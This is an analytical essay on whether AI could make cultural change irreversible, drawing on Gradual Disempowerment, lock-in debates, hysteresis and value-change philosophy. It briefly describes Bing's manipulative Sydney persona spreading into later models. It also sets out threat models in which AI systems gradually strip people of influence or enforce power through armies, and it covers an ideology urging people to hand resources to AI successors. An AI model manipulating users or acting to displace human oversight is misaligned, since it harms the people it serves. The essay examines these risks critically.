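# Whether AI-driven cultural change could become irreversible

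## The claim that AI could change culture permanently

Researchers who study cultural evolution use "culture" to mean whatever people learn from one another, including beliefs, practices, values, skills and styles. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help to write, compose, teach and recommend a growing part of it. Some researchers think the resulting change could become irreversible in practice, meaning that nobody would have both the means and the will to undo it within the period that matters. Others doubt this because cultures have so often reversed earlier changes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) set out a version of the claim that later writers have taken up. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power, and it devotes one chapter to culture.

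### How a recipe evolves

The argument uses terms from the study of cultural evolution. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three processes: variation (different versions of a trait exist in a population), transmission (people pass the trait on by teaching, imitation or media) and selection (some traits become more common because more people adopt them).

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) uses a recipe for Black Forest cake to illustrate how culture varies, is passed on and is selected. One baker adds more cherries and another uses local fruit, which produces several versions of the cake. The bakers teach their children, print the recipe or post a photograph. Other people copy some versions more than others, perhaps for the taste or because the ingredients are easy to find, and lately because the cake looks good on a phone. Some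 recipes never appear, such as one millions of words long, which no cook could follow, or one that kills the cook.

*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) objects to the comparison with Darwin on the grounds that people deliberately rework ideas as they think about them, rather than passively copying them. The argument about AI can survive that objection because it mainly needs the weaker claim that a trait must have someone or something to carry it.

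### Where AI now comes in

An AI system can take part in the variation, transmission and selection of culture. With a cake recipe, for example, a chatbot can invent a variant and explain it to a beginner, and a recommendation algorithm can choose whose photograph of the cake appears in the feed. Earlier upheavals could also affect several of these processes at once. Between 1300 and 1600, Europeans adopted gunpowder and printing and regained a taste for classical art, which Brinkmann and colleagues class as shifts in variation, transmission and selection respectively.

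Estimates of how much text AI now produces vary considerably, mostly because researchers count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the increase was accelerating. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) estimated about one in ten for July. Part of the gap probably comes from the higher estimate's statistical correction for detector errors and the make-up of the sample. Old pages lower both figures. Among pages that went online after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Pew's share was more than a third, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). The search-marketing firm Graphite found that AI wrote about half of new articles, a share that has stayed level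 since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

AI's share of what people read may be smaller than its share of what is published. Graphite found that AI-written articles do far worse than human ones in search and discovery, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026). Music shows a similar gap. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, but they draw only 1 to 3% of streams, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, so real listening to them may be well under 1% of the total.

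Even small amounts of AI-generated music reach a lot of people. The *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 listeners who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. It also reports that 74% of streaming users surveyed in eight countries thought their own playlists had none. The two percentages describe different groups, so they give only a rough idea of how many listeners are mistaken.

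Chatbots matter most for transmission, because people learn from them directly. Around half of American adults use them, and 24% use them daily, according to Pew Research Center. Jungco (2026), in *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*, reported that nearly two-thirds of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used a chatbot and more than half use AI for schoolwork. What people learn this way can stay with them. The quality of professional play in the board game Go barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose abruptly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players copied some of its moves and, less predictably, began to invent moves that neither earlier players nor the program had used.

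In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested when AI has a lasting influence on culture. People in their experiment kept and passed on strategies discovered by a machine when those strategies were hard to find unaided, possible to learn and clearly useful. In simulations without those conditions, the machine's influence stayed limited. This kind of lasting influence is not a loss of control, since people kept the strategies because they worked.

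Algorithms have a longer history in selection than in other parts of cultural change. A recommender may show a user a book because someone with similar tastes liked it, and its suggestions of whom to follow also change whom people learn from. Yet people can set the rules that these systems apply. Deezer used a detector to keep more than 42 million AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. People also shape how AI systems behave by choosing among them, which *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats as selection in its own right.

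### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues begin with culture's dependence on human hosts, the people who remember, practice and pass on its traits. Some traits, such as crafts, money and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help their hosts. Others spread much like parasites, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. But when a parasitic trait badly damaged a community, the community tended to lose out to its neighbors, and the trait declined with it. Sahoo (2026) restates the argument as a policy problem in *Memetic Capture* and calls this protection "weak but real." People have also steered culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and content moderation.

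The argument then depends on a difference between AI and older media. Printing presses copied what people wrote for other people to read, whereas AI systems can write text, distribute it and process it at the receiving end, so they could eventually replace people in all three roles. Sahoo adds the role of conversation partner, since people have always worked out their values by talking with others who have values of their own. Once AI systems fill enough of these roles, a cultural trait no longer has to suit people to last. Kulveit and colleagues expect selection to favor traits that AI systems can easily interpret or pass on, or that benefit those systems.

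An early example of a pattern that AI systems reproduce easily is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the material entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, would then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. But much of the spread was due to people, who shared Sydney because they found it fascinating, and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to keep the persona from emerging.

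AI could replace people in much of culture without anyone planning it. AI companions and tutors are more patient than people, and AI-made stories and songs are cheap and can fit one person's taste. Network effects would then add pressure. Once much of conversation and entertainment runs through AI systems, each new user makes it harder for everyone else to stay away without missing out. Kulveit and colleagues imagine parts of culture that people could enter only through an AI intermediary, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Network effects bear more directly on permanence than anything else in the chapter, because they could keep people using these systems even if each would prefer to leave, though the pressure would weaken if people left in groups.

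The speed of AI-driven change is a separate worry, even if human taste still decides what spreads. Societies learned to cope with spam, online radicalization and addictive games slowly, through years of bad experience. AI systems can generate and test versions of a message much faster than people can. They could find psychological weak points sooner, sharpen conspiracy theories and political narratives, and displace customs that took centuries to settle, all before anyone had learned what to guard against. This worry depends on defenses staying slow. Some will get faster, since AI systems can also detect and filter such content, and which side gains more from the speed is still an open empirical question.

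The chapter distinguishes two outcomes by how badly people fare:

- In *relative* disempowerment, human culture flourishes but loses its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and connections between tribes are in some ways livelier than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. People would get most of their culture from AI systems and might enjoy it. The authors do not call this obviously bad, but people would be much less able to correct its course.
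- In *absolute* disempowerment, people no longer benefit. Culture might move too fast for them to understand, or it might work against them, with AI networks using people as a resource in ideological contests that they barely follow.

The claim rests on argument, supported by analogies from biology and some present trends. Kulveit and colleagues published a later version as a position paper at a 2025 machine-learning conference, and the culture chapter reports no experiment. The argument is currently weakest on the role of the audience. AI may write half of new articles, but people still do most of the reading, listening and paying, and they could restrain culture through those choices whoever produces it. Kulveit and colleagues respond that culture also shapes what people want, so their choices are not an independent check. That seems right, but it does not establish how far AI could change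 what people want.

### The Xhosa prophecy

Kulveit later illustrated the limit on harmful traits with a case from southern Africa. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better herds and drive out the British. An epidemic among the cattle made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 animals, and a year later some 40,000 people had starved to death.

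Nobody believes the prophecy now because, according to Kulveit, it ruined its followers. Similarly, a germ that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of them. But this limit protects only the species the germ depends on. A virus that circulates in bats and occasionally infects people can be very deadly to people and still spread among bats. In the same way, a belief that passed mainly between AI systems could persist despite harming the people who believed it.

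So far, the examples of AI systems passing on culture are trivial. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, advice that came from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup, but the recipe did not become a human custom.

The Xhosa history supports the argument less well than Kulveit's post implies. The Xhosa did not die out, and one reader replied that they now number more than nine million. Presumably the belief collapsed largely because survivors could see that the ancestors had not appeared. If so, AI carriers would remove only part of the old protection against harmful beliefs. People could still drop a belief that visibly fails, although this works badly when the harm comes late or affects everyone at once, leaving no unharmed group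 for comparison.

Readers also asked why a culture that no longer depended on people would become hostile to them rather than indifferent. One pointed out that most of the world's ideas have never depended on Xhosa believers, and the Xhosa are still here.

The readers are right on the narrow point that removing a limit on harm does not create selection pressure toward harm. When Kulveit writes that an AI-carried culture could be "arbitrarily bad for humans," he is describing what would become possible, not what is likely. But indifference can still do damage where resources are scarce. Elsewhere, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes AI-run businesses bidding up the price of land, energy and raw materials, without any ill will, until people struggle to afford necessities. Similarly, British colonists wanted Xhosa land, and their culture did not depend on Xhosa believers.

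Kulveit considers it more likely than mass self-destruction that people will be persuaded to spend their wealth on spreading particular traits. As long as people own wealth, a trait that persuades them to do this will spread better than one that leaves them alone. When pressed for examples, he listed people who come to regard AIs as humanity's rightful successors and give them resources, and people who plug themselves into machines that supply pleasure and stop caring about anything else. One reader agreed that many people may use their resources badly, but thought these cases differed only in degree from other bad uses.

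Selection does act on people in this case, so part of the old limit returns. A trait that depends on human money and labor does worse if it bankrupts the people who supply them. People still build, power and repair the machines today, so on this reasoning the danger would be greatest later, once AI systems could maintain themselves without human help while people still had things worth taking.

### What would entrench a change, and what would reverse it

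Several forces could make a cultural change hard to reverse. People lose skills that they stop practicing, and may stop investing in them as soon as they expect machines to take over. Dissent fades if dissenters cannot find an audience. People whose values have changed may approve of the change, and Kulveit predicts that disempowerment will feel fine to those living through it. AI-made text and images also become training data for later systems, which may then repeat the same patterns. Together, these forces could produce lock-in, a sharp narrowing of the long-run outcomes that remain likely. Revivals of abandoned practices, enclaves that keep what the surrounding society gave up, and countercultures all work against lock-in. New generations do not always want what their parents wanted, and archives let people relearn some of what nobody alive remembers.

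## What it means for a cultural change to be irreversible

A cultural change might be irreversible because reversing it is impossible, too expensive or too slow, or because nobody wants to reverse it. Establishing each of these obstacles takes different evidence, and whether archives, enclaves or new generations could reverse the change depends on which obstacles are present. For example, if nobody wants to revive an old practice, an archive that preserves every detail of it won't change that.

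### Four kinds of obstacle

Some cultural losses cannot be undone. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350, according to the philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). Historians can still read some Cathar texts and the records of the Inquisition, but they cannot recover any Cathar teachings that were never written down.

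Other changes are possible to undo, but doing so would cost too much. In 1928 Turkey replaced the Arabic script with a Latin alphabet. Scholars still read the old script, so Turkey could in principle return to it. But it would have to teach the old script to the whole population and reprint most of what people read, and the cost rises with every book published in the new alphabet.

Sometimes people could recover a lost practice, but not quickly enough when they need it. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder retells the story of a small party of explorers who ran out of food while crossing Australia in 1860. A local Aboriginal group gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers later found the plant themselves, pounded it into flour and baked it, but they grew weaker, and some starved. Nardoo is indigestible and mildly toxic unless it is prepared by an elaborate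 method that Aboriginal people had developed over many generations. The explorers had never known this method, so they were not strictly recovering a lost practice. But a society that gave up a skill and then suddenly needed it would face the same problem, even if somebody nearby still had the knowledge.

Finally, a change can last because hardly anyone wants to undo it. Europeans and Americans once settled questions of honor by dueling. They could revive the practice, since the rule books survive, plenty of people can fence or shoot, and legislatures could change the laws against it, but hardly anyone campaigns for that. Few people regret the loss of dueling, which shows that an irreversible change can be good.

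Kulveit and colleagues' argument makes the lack of any wish to go back the most worrying obstacle to reversal, because people who feel fine about losing influence won't try to regain it. This obstacle is also less permanent than the others, since tastes can shift within a decade, though such a shift would not bring back an unrecorded sermon.

### When the cause goes away and the change stays

Removing the cause of a change does not always restore the old state. Scientists and economists call this hysteresis. Vallinder gives the cultural example of the plough, which took more physical strength than other ways of farming and so encouraged a sharper division of labor between men and women. Societies that relied heavily on the plough still have more unequal gender norms, long after machines took over much of the heavy work. Such findings call for some caution. The philosopher David Thorstad argues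 that there are few established cases of very long-lasting effects and that some of them have other explanations, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper.

An example shows how hysteresis can arise. Suppose that everyone in a town sings together on Friday evenings. Each person values the singing at 2 points and the company at up to 8, in proportion to the share of the town that comes. An evening at home is worth 5 points. Then a service offering AI-made entertainment raises the value of staying home to 11, but the service shuts down a year later.

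| Stage | Evening at home | Going to sing | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the service | 5 | 10 (everyone is there) | Everyone sings |
| While it runs | 11 | 10, falling to 2 as people leave | Everyone stays home |
| After it closes | 5 | 2 (nobody is there) | Everyone still stays home |

An evening at home is worth the same as it was at the start, but nobody goes out to sing because the first person to arrive would find an empty hall. Economists say that an activity like this has increasing returns, meaning each person gains more when more people take part. The singing would restart on its own only if the value of an evening at home fell below 2.

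People could also return together. If 40% of the town came back on the same night, each would get 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 points, slightly more than from staying home, so others would have a reason to follow. If only 30% came, each would get 4.4 points, and the revival would fail.

Hysteresis therefore makes a change harder to reverse, but not irreversible. The example probably exaggerates the difficulty because everyone in it has the same tastes. In a real town, a few keen singers would turn up to a nearly empty hall, which would make it easier for the next few to join them. But the example also leaves out forgetting. After twenty years at home, people might no longer know the songs.

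### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Lock-in is a related idea, but it concerns which futures remain likely rather than whether people can go back. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman defined it in *AGI and Lock-in*, a paper about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. A feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterward, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. Values would lock in if all powerful actors came to hold values from a much smaller set than before and were very unlikely to adopt any others.

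Either lock-in or irreversible loss can occur without the other. Suppose a language has an even chance of surviving the next two centuries, and that chance drops to 5% when its schools close. The language's fate is then largely locked in, although it has not yet lost any speakers and people could still rescue it. Conversely, a folk song can be permanently lost when its last singer dies, while the future of music stays as open as it was.

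MacAskill considers this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape. In some of the cases he regards as central, people in power could change society but never choose to. Defining lock-in as any state that lasts would also leave out some cases. A society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, never staying in one condition for long. An early event might also shape a future that keeps changing. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of AI far more capable than people, its form of government might change many times, yet the long run could still depend on which country had become dominant. Because no sharp threshold separates a "significant" fall in uncertainty from a smaller one, there is no clear line between lock-in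 and ordinary path dependence, in which an outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise.

His own term covers effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifespan, and that predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. Forethought's later paper *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) returns to the older word "lock-in", using it for civilization entering, or starting to slide toward, a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Both standards are much stricter than the question about AI and culture requires. A change that lasted three hundred years would probably fail them, but it would be permanent for everyone now alive and for their grandchildren.

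### Extending control step by step

MacAskill thinks a group might need to secure power for only a short time in order to keep it permanently. For example, the leaders of a world government who can secure their position for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the following 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity." It implies that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to hold power indefinitely.

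The argument depends on each step lasting twice as long as the one before. If the first step lasts 10 years and each step has a 90% chance of success, the government has about a 35% chance of surviving ten steps, which cover 10,230 years. If every step lasted only 10 years, the same period would take 1,023 steps, and the chance of surviving would be practically zero. Even with doubling, a constant 10% risk per step would eventually bring the government down, so it would have to keep reducing the risk to rule indefinitely.

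MacAskill gives several reasons to think that advanced AI would make irreversible cultural change possible. A government could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, and store copies in many places. It could then consult the original copy from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. Better forecasting would prevent many mistakes, and leaders who never died would not have to be replaced by successors who might hold different values. These mechanisms are speculative, but they address the risk that matters here, the risk of failure at each step.

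The argument applies less well to culture. If one generation learns mainly from AI tutors, fewer people may train as teachers, which leaves the next generation with less choice. This is a kind of step-by-step entrenchment, but no ruler is watching for threats and dealing with them, so there is less reason to expect each step to last longer than the one before.

### The "washing out" objection

A common objection to claims of irreversibility is that the effects of present events wash out over time. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel uses this objection against the view that effects on the very distant future should guide decisions today. He argues that nobody can justifiably believe that anything people do now will noticeably improve the world a billion years from now. If a chain of effects has a 50% chance of breaking in each century, its chance of lasting that long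 is less than one in a number with a million zeros. Thorstad makes a version of the objection about forecasting, arguing that when people cannot tell whether an act's distant effects will be wonderful or terrible, the possibilities cancel out in expectation.

MacAskill replies that constant upheaval in the past does not guarantee constant upheaval in the future. A roulette ball, for example, bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. This analogy shows only that upheaval can end. Whether it will end depends on the technologies of control he describes and on who gets them.

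The objection is much weaker for AI and culture because the period is much shorter. If an effect has the same 50% risk of ending each century, it still has a one in four chance of lasting two hundred years.

### Hanson's criticism

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson criticizes MacAskill's idea of value lock-in for treating two different processes as one. In one, an immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any departure from them. In the other, competition among many groups might slowly make the fittest values the most common, with nobody in charge.

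Hanson finds the takeover unlikely. He argues that immortality is not enough to produce one, since we can easily imagine immortals competing with each other. Immortality also does not keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values change a great deal. Software does not age either, but people keep changing its goals, and it still decays. He also doubts that a single AI would suddenly improve enough to outpace everyone else.

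Checking an AI against its original copy would partly answer the point about stable values, because no firm or city can bring back its founders to ask what they meant. But this reply assumes that engineers can give an AI lasting goals, and it does little to answer Hanson's doubts about a takeover.

A central power strong enough to prevent lock-in by limiting competition between nations or values could also freeze values in place, and Hanson thinks it would freeze them much faster than competition would. He says MacAskill overlooked this risk, but Forethought's later work considers it. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a world government that cuts the risk of human extinction this century from 1% to zero but makes the whole future 5% less valuable through authoritarian control and lost diversity. Forethought judges that this would be worse than having no such government. As a compromise,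 Vallinder suggests locking in only what prevents further lock-in, though he worries that even a democratic world government might leave too little room for competition.

Hanson's distinction is useful because Kulveit and colleagues describe a competitive process in which traits spread with nobody in charge. Doubts about a sudden takeover therefore do little to weaken their argument.

### The value of keeping an option open

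Even when a permanent change looks like an improvement, delaying the decision can have a value of its own if people can learn something useful in the meantime. Economists first worked this out for wilderness, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and in work by Claude Henry the same year. They call the value of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that it does not depend on any dislike of risk.

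Suppose that a city runs a school where master carvers teach apprentices. It could close the school and rely on AI-guided machines, which would bring a benefit of 50 in each of two periods. Closing is permanent, because the masters would retire and their skills would go with them. Keeping the school is worth 30 in the first period. In the second it is worth either 100 or 10, with equal probability, depending on how much people turn out to value hand carving. The city will know which by then. Its choices have these expected values (averages weighted by probability):

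- **Close now:** 50 + 50 = 100.
- **Commit to keeping the school:** 30 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) = 85.
- **Keep it for now and decide later:** 30 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50) = 105.

A city that compared only the two commitments would close the school. Waiting is better because the city can keep the school if carving proves valuable and close it if it doesn't. The quasi-option value is 5, which is the value of waiting minus the value of the better commitment.

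The advantage of waiting comes entirely from learning. If the city learned nothing by waiting, it would keep the school in the second period, since keeping it yields 55 on average and closing it yields 50, and would end up with a total of 85. Even with learning, waiting can be the worse choice. If the school were worth only 20 in the first period, waiting would yield 95, and the city should close the school at once.

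Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids spending that could not be recovered but allows irreversible warming. A child who goes without a good AI tutor for five years also cannot get those years back. And the value of waiting is not always large. A study of Costa Rican forests found that it justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

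In culture, there is at least good reason to expect learning. As Vallinder points out, people today find some values of almost every earlier era defective or horrifying, and later generations will probably think the same about some of ours. A harder problem is that the calculation assumes a fixed standard. If AI changes what the city's residents care about during the wait, they may judge the school by values they would have rejected at the start.

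### What a reversal needs

To reverse a cultural change, people need four things at the same time. The list is this report's own test, not an established one.

1. **A record or memory of the old practice.** Without one, people can invent something similar but cannot know how close it is.
2. **People able to do it or relearn it.** The explorers in Australia had the plant and a strong motive, but they could not work out the preparation before they starved.
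3. **People who want it.** Dueling has records and capable people, but almost no one wants it back.
4. **The power to act.** This includes money, legal freedom and enough people willing to move together. Surviving Cathars knew their faith and presumably wanted to keep it, but they could not practice it safely.

A strong desire to revive an old skill can sometimes make up for poor records, because people who want it badly enough can pay experts to reconstruct it. AI could help by searching archives and teaching beginners, even while it makes people less interested in the skill.

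A restored practice is rarely identical to the old one. The OECD chapter notes that a forest that regrows on cleared land may look like the original but have a different ecology. Similarly, people who revive a practice fill gaps in the record with guesses and have their own reasons for reviving it. If reversing a change required an exact copy of the old practice, almost every cultural change would be irreversible, including many that nobody minds. A fairer standard is whether people can recover the parts of the practice they wanted back.

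## Philosophical arguments: can people with changed values judge the change?

Asking people whether a cultural change was good works badly when the change also altered what they value. A value change is self-endorsing if the people who undergo it approve of it by their new values. Their approval is no evidence that the change was good, because they would approve either way. Earlier people's disapproval does not prove that it was bad, since their values also came from the culture they grew up in.

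Suppose that families in a town write their own eulogies. Over forty years they hand the job to AI systems, and their values shift too. The older residents believed that the effort of writing was part of honoring the dead. Their grandchildren care more about a polished speech that comforts the mourners. On a scale from 0 to 10, they might rate the two practices like this:

| | Families write the eulogies | AI systems write them |
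|---|---|---|
| By the old values | 8 | 3 |
| By the new values | 4 | 9 |

The older residents see a fall of 5 points, and their grandchildren see a rise of 5. If each generation were surveyed about its own time, satisfaction would appear to rise from 8 to 9. But that comparison assumes that a point means the same to both generations, and it leaves out how much the older residents would have disliked the result. The table gives no basis for choosing which row to use.

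### From one life to a whole population

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in individual lives. Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour, a change he called adaptive preference formation. If only the fox's wants count, he loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them seems a bad reason to keep them from him. A whole population's preferences could change in the same way. If AI systems took over most composing, people might decide that writing music was never worth the trouble, and a survey would find no loss. A preference that came only from a lack of options may at least weaken when the options return.

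Some philosophers defend many adaptive preferences as rational. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching, for example, is not fooling herself. These philosophers would separate good adaptations from bad ones by asking whether the person endorses the new preference on reflection. This test can work for one preference, because the dancer can still judge it by the rest of her values, but it works much less well when most of a person's values have changed together.

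In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. On this view, if he changes and asks her to break the promise, he is no longer the man who could release her from it. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that living by such a view might be far harder than Parfit allows.

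A population could imitate the Russian by writing its values into a constitution that later generations can barely amend. The case for doing so is weaker than his, because he was restraining his own later self, while a generation that entrenches its values restrains other people, who never promised anything. Slaveholders could also have used such a constitution to protect slavery.

L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. She imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires all recommend it, but their advice may reflect values they gained from the change. Paul concludes that people cannot make such a choice by comparing how good each life would feel to them, but they can ask whether they want to discover what the new life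 is like. A population has an advantage over an individual because some people can try a change while others watch for effects such as illness or debt, but children born after the change never get to make that choice.

Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a change should take a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. In the eulogy example, if the old values get weight *w* and the new ones get 1 − *w*, family-written eulogies score 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and AI-written ones score 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*). The scores are equal when *w* is one half, so the change counts as an improvement if the new values get more than half the weight. Giving every person equal weight would usually favor a lasting change, because later generations eventually outnumber the people who lived before the change.

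If the town had kept its old practice, perhaps nobody would ever have held the new values. Suppose we judge each option only by the values people would hold under it. Family-written eulogies now score 8, and AI-written ones beat them only if the old values get less than a sixth of the weight. Averaging makes these choices explicit, but people still have to choose the weights, and they will choose them using the values they have at the time.

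### A culture that approves of losing influence

In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit predicts that people will develop a culture that justifies their own disempowerment and even presents it as moral progress. A vote would not protect them because, as he points out, the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle.

Another essay by Kulveit, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, describes how such a culture could arise. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, yet they want to think of themselves as good. Others grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. Ideas that relieve this discomfort can spread whether or not they are true. The belief that AI should replace humanity relieves much of it at once, because it presents the builders as heroes and obsolescence as progress. Kulveit quotes several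 technologists who already speak this way, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called future machines our "mind children." Supporters can also appeal to the history of moral progress by arguing that favoring humans over AI repeats the mistake of racism.

Kulveit leaves aside whether these beliefs are true, and his explanation does not show that they are false, because a comforting idea can be correct. Fear of obsolescence also gives people a motive to reject the case for AI successors, however good it is. A handful of quotations from prominent technologists does not show that the public is coming to share these beliefs.

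He thinks the ideology is false and dangerous, for reasons separate from the account of why its ideas spread. One is that people today are in no position to make a permanent decision for everyone who comes later, and a wiser humanity could still choose to hand over control. This objection is stronger than the account of why the ideas spread because it doesn't depend on first settling whose values are correct.

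### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks modern values started to go wrong long before AI. *Our Big Oops* starts from the same protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is that harmful ways of life tend to die out. This protection works only if there is enough variety among cultures and enough selection between them to keep up with environmental change and cultural drift. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease.

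Hanson argues that those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single elite world culture. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and activists push for changes that have little to do with survival. Wealth and peace keep maladapted cultures alive. He limits the argument to norms that individuals cannot easily change on their own, since businesses and technologies still vary and compete. His main evidence is falling fertility. If current trends continue, he expects small, insular religious groups with many children to dominate eventually.

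The obvious reply is to ask who would be worse off. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if a more adaptive culture replaces the modern liberal one, selection is working as it should. The losses Hanson fears, such as less liberty and innovation, are losses by the standards of the culture he considers maladapted. Hanson answered in the comments that people who value parts of their culture should want to know that it is under threat. That is reasonable, but it makes his argument a warning that modern culture may not survive rather than evidence that its values are mistaken.

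*Considerations on Cultural Drift* is more sympathetic but suspects a similar circularity, since Hanson blames weak selection for the problem yet wants to protect cherished values from selection. It also doubts his forecast that innovation will stop as population falls. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, wrote that its results were not a forecast. Selection among ideas also does not require whole populations to die out. Slavery, for example, lost acceptance mostly because people changed their minds or their laws, while the descendants of slaveholders lived on.

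Even if Hanson is right about drift, a trait that survives need not be good. Conquest and slavery, for example, enriched many societies that practiced them. Hanson thinks AI systems could add to the selection pressure if they were free to develop cultures independently of people, which is the situation that worries Kulveit.

In *Moral Compromise*, Hanson describes explaining cultural drift to 75 teenagers. Their most common objection was that they did not want to question the morals they had inherited about matters such as war, slavery and democracy. They were right to think slavery wrong, but their confidence does not show that they were right, because many children in slaveholding societies grew up just as confident that it was acceptable.

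### The case of moral progress

The abolition of slavery is a hard case for anyone who distrusts self-endorsing value change, because it altered the standards by which later generations judged it. Slaveholders and their descendants could fill in a table like the one about eulogies. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) surveys attempts to explain why changes such as abolition and the end of foot-binding count as improvements. Many philosophers start from examples they expect readers to accept, but critics object that this takes present-day standards for granted.

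*Whither Moral Progress?* illustrates the danger with an imaginary chart of how far past values were from present ones. The gap shrinks toward the present, so history looks like progress however values have changed. *Value evolution* goes further and argues that no observation could show, even in principle, that values have improved.

The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests that people are slowly discovering moral truths. His evidence is that attitudes to slavery, torture, war and women's suffrage have moved in the same liberal direction over centuries and in almost every country. In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson replies that rational learning should not produce a steady trend, because people who can predict that they will think better of democracy next year should think better of it now. He considers growing wealth a better explanation, because national values shift as countries get richer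 and shift abruptly when wealth jumps. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) compares the worldwide agreement to the spread of neckties, which nobody takes as proof that wearing ties is objectively right.

The necktie comparison weakens Huemer's argument because countries copied one another, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The point about wealth is less decisive, because wealth might change values for reasons unrelated to truth, or it might give people the security and education to take strangers' interests seriously.

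Abolition has better support than the approval of later generations, because enslaved people objected to slavery at the time, by values they already held, and many risked their lives to escape it. A table with one row for "the old values" would leave out the values of enslaved people. Nobody needs new values to see that after abolition fewer people were sold or separated from their children, or that those people had wanted it to stop. *Value evolution* therefore overstates its case. An AI-driven change might offer no comparable evidence. If everyone's values shifted together and nobody minded the losses any longer, no group's objections could show that something had gone wrong.

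Philosophers also disagree about whether moral progress tends to continue. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues that the right mechanisms and institutions push societies steadily toward improvement. Buchanan and Powell think the recent trend toward extending moral concern to more people is not inevitable, and perhaps not even probable, because it depends on extensive cultural and institutional support. If they are right, we can infer little from past progress about what will happen once AI has changed the institutions that produced it.

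### Ways to tell good changes from bad ones

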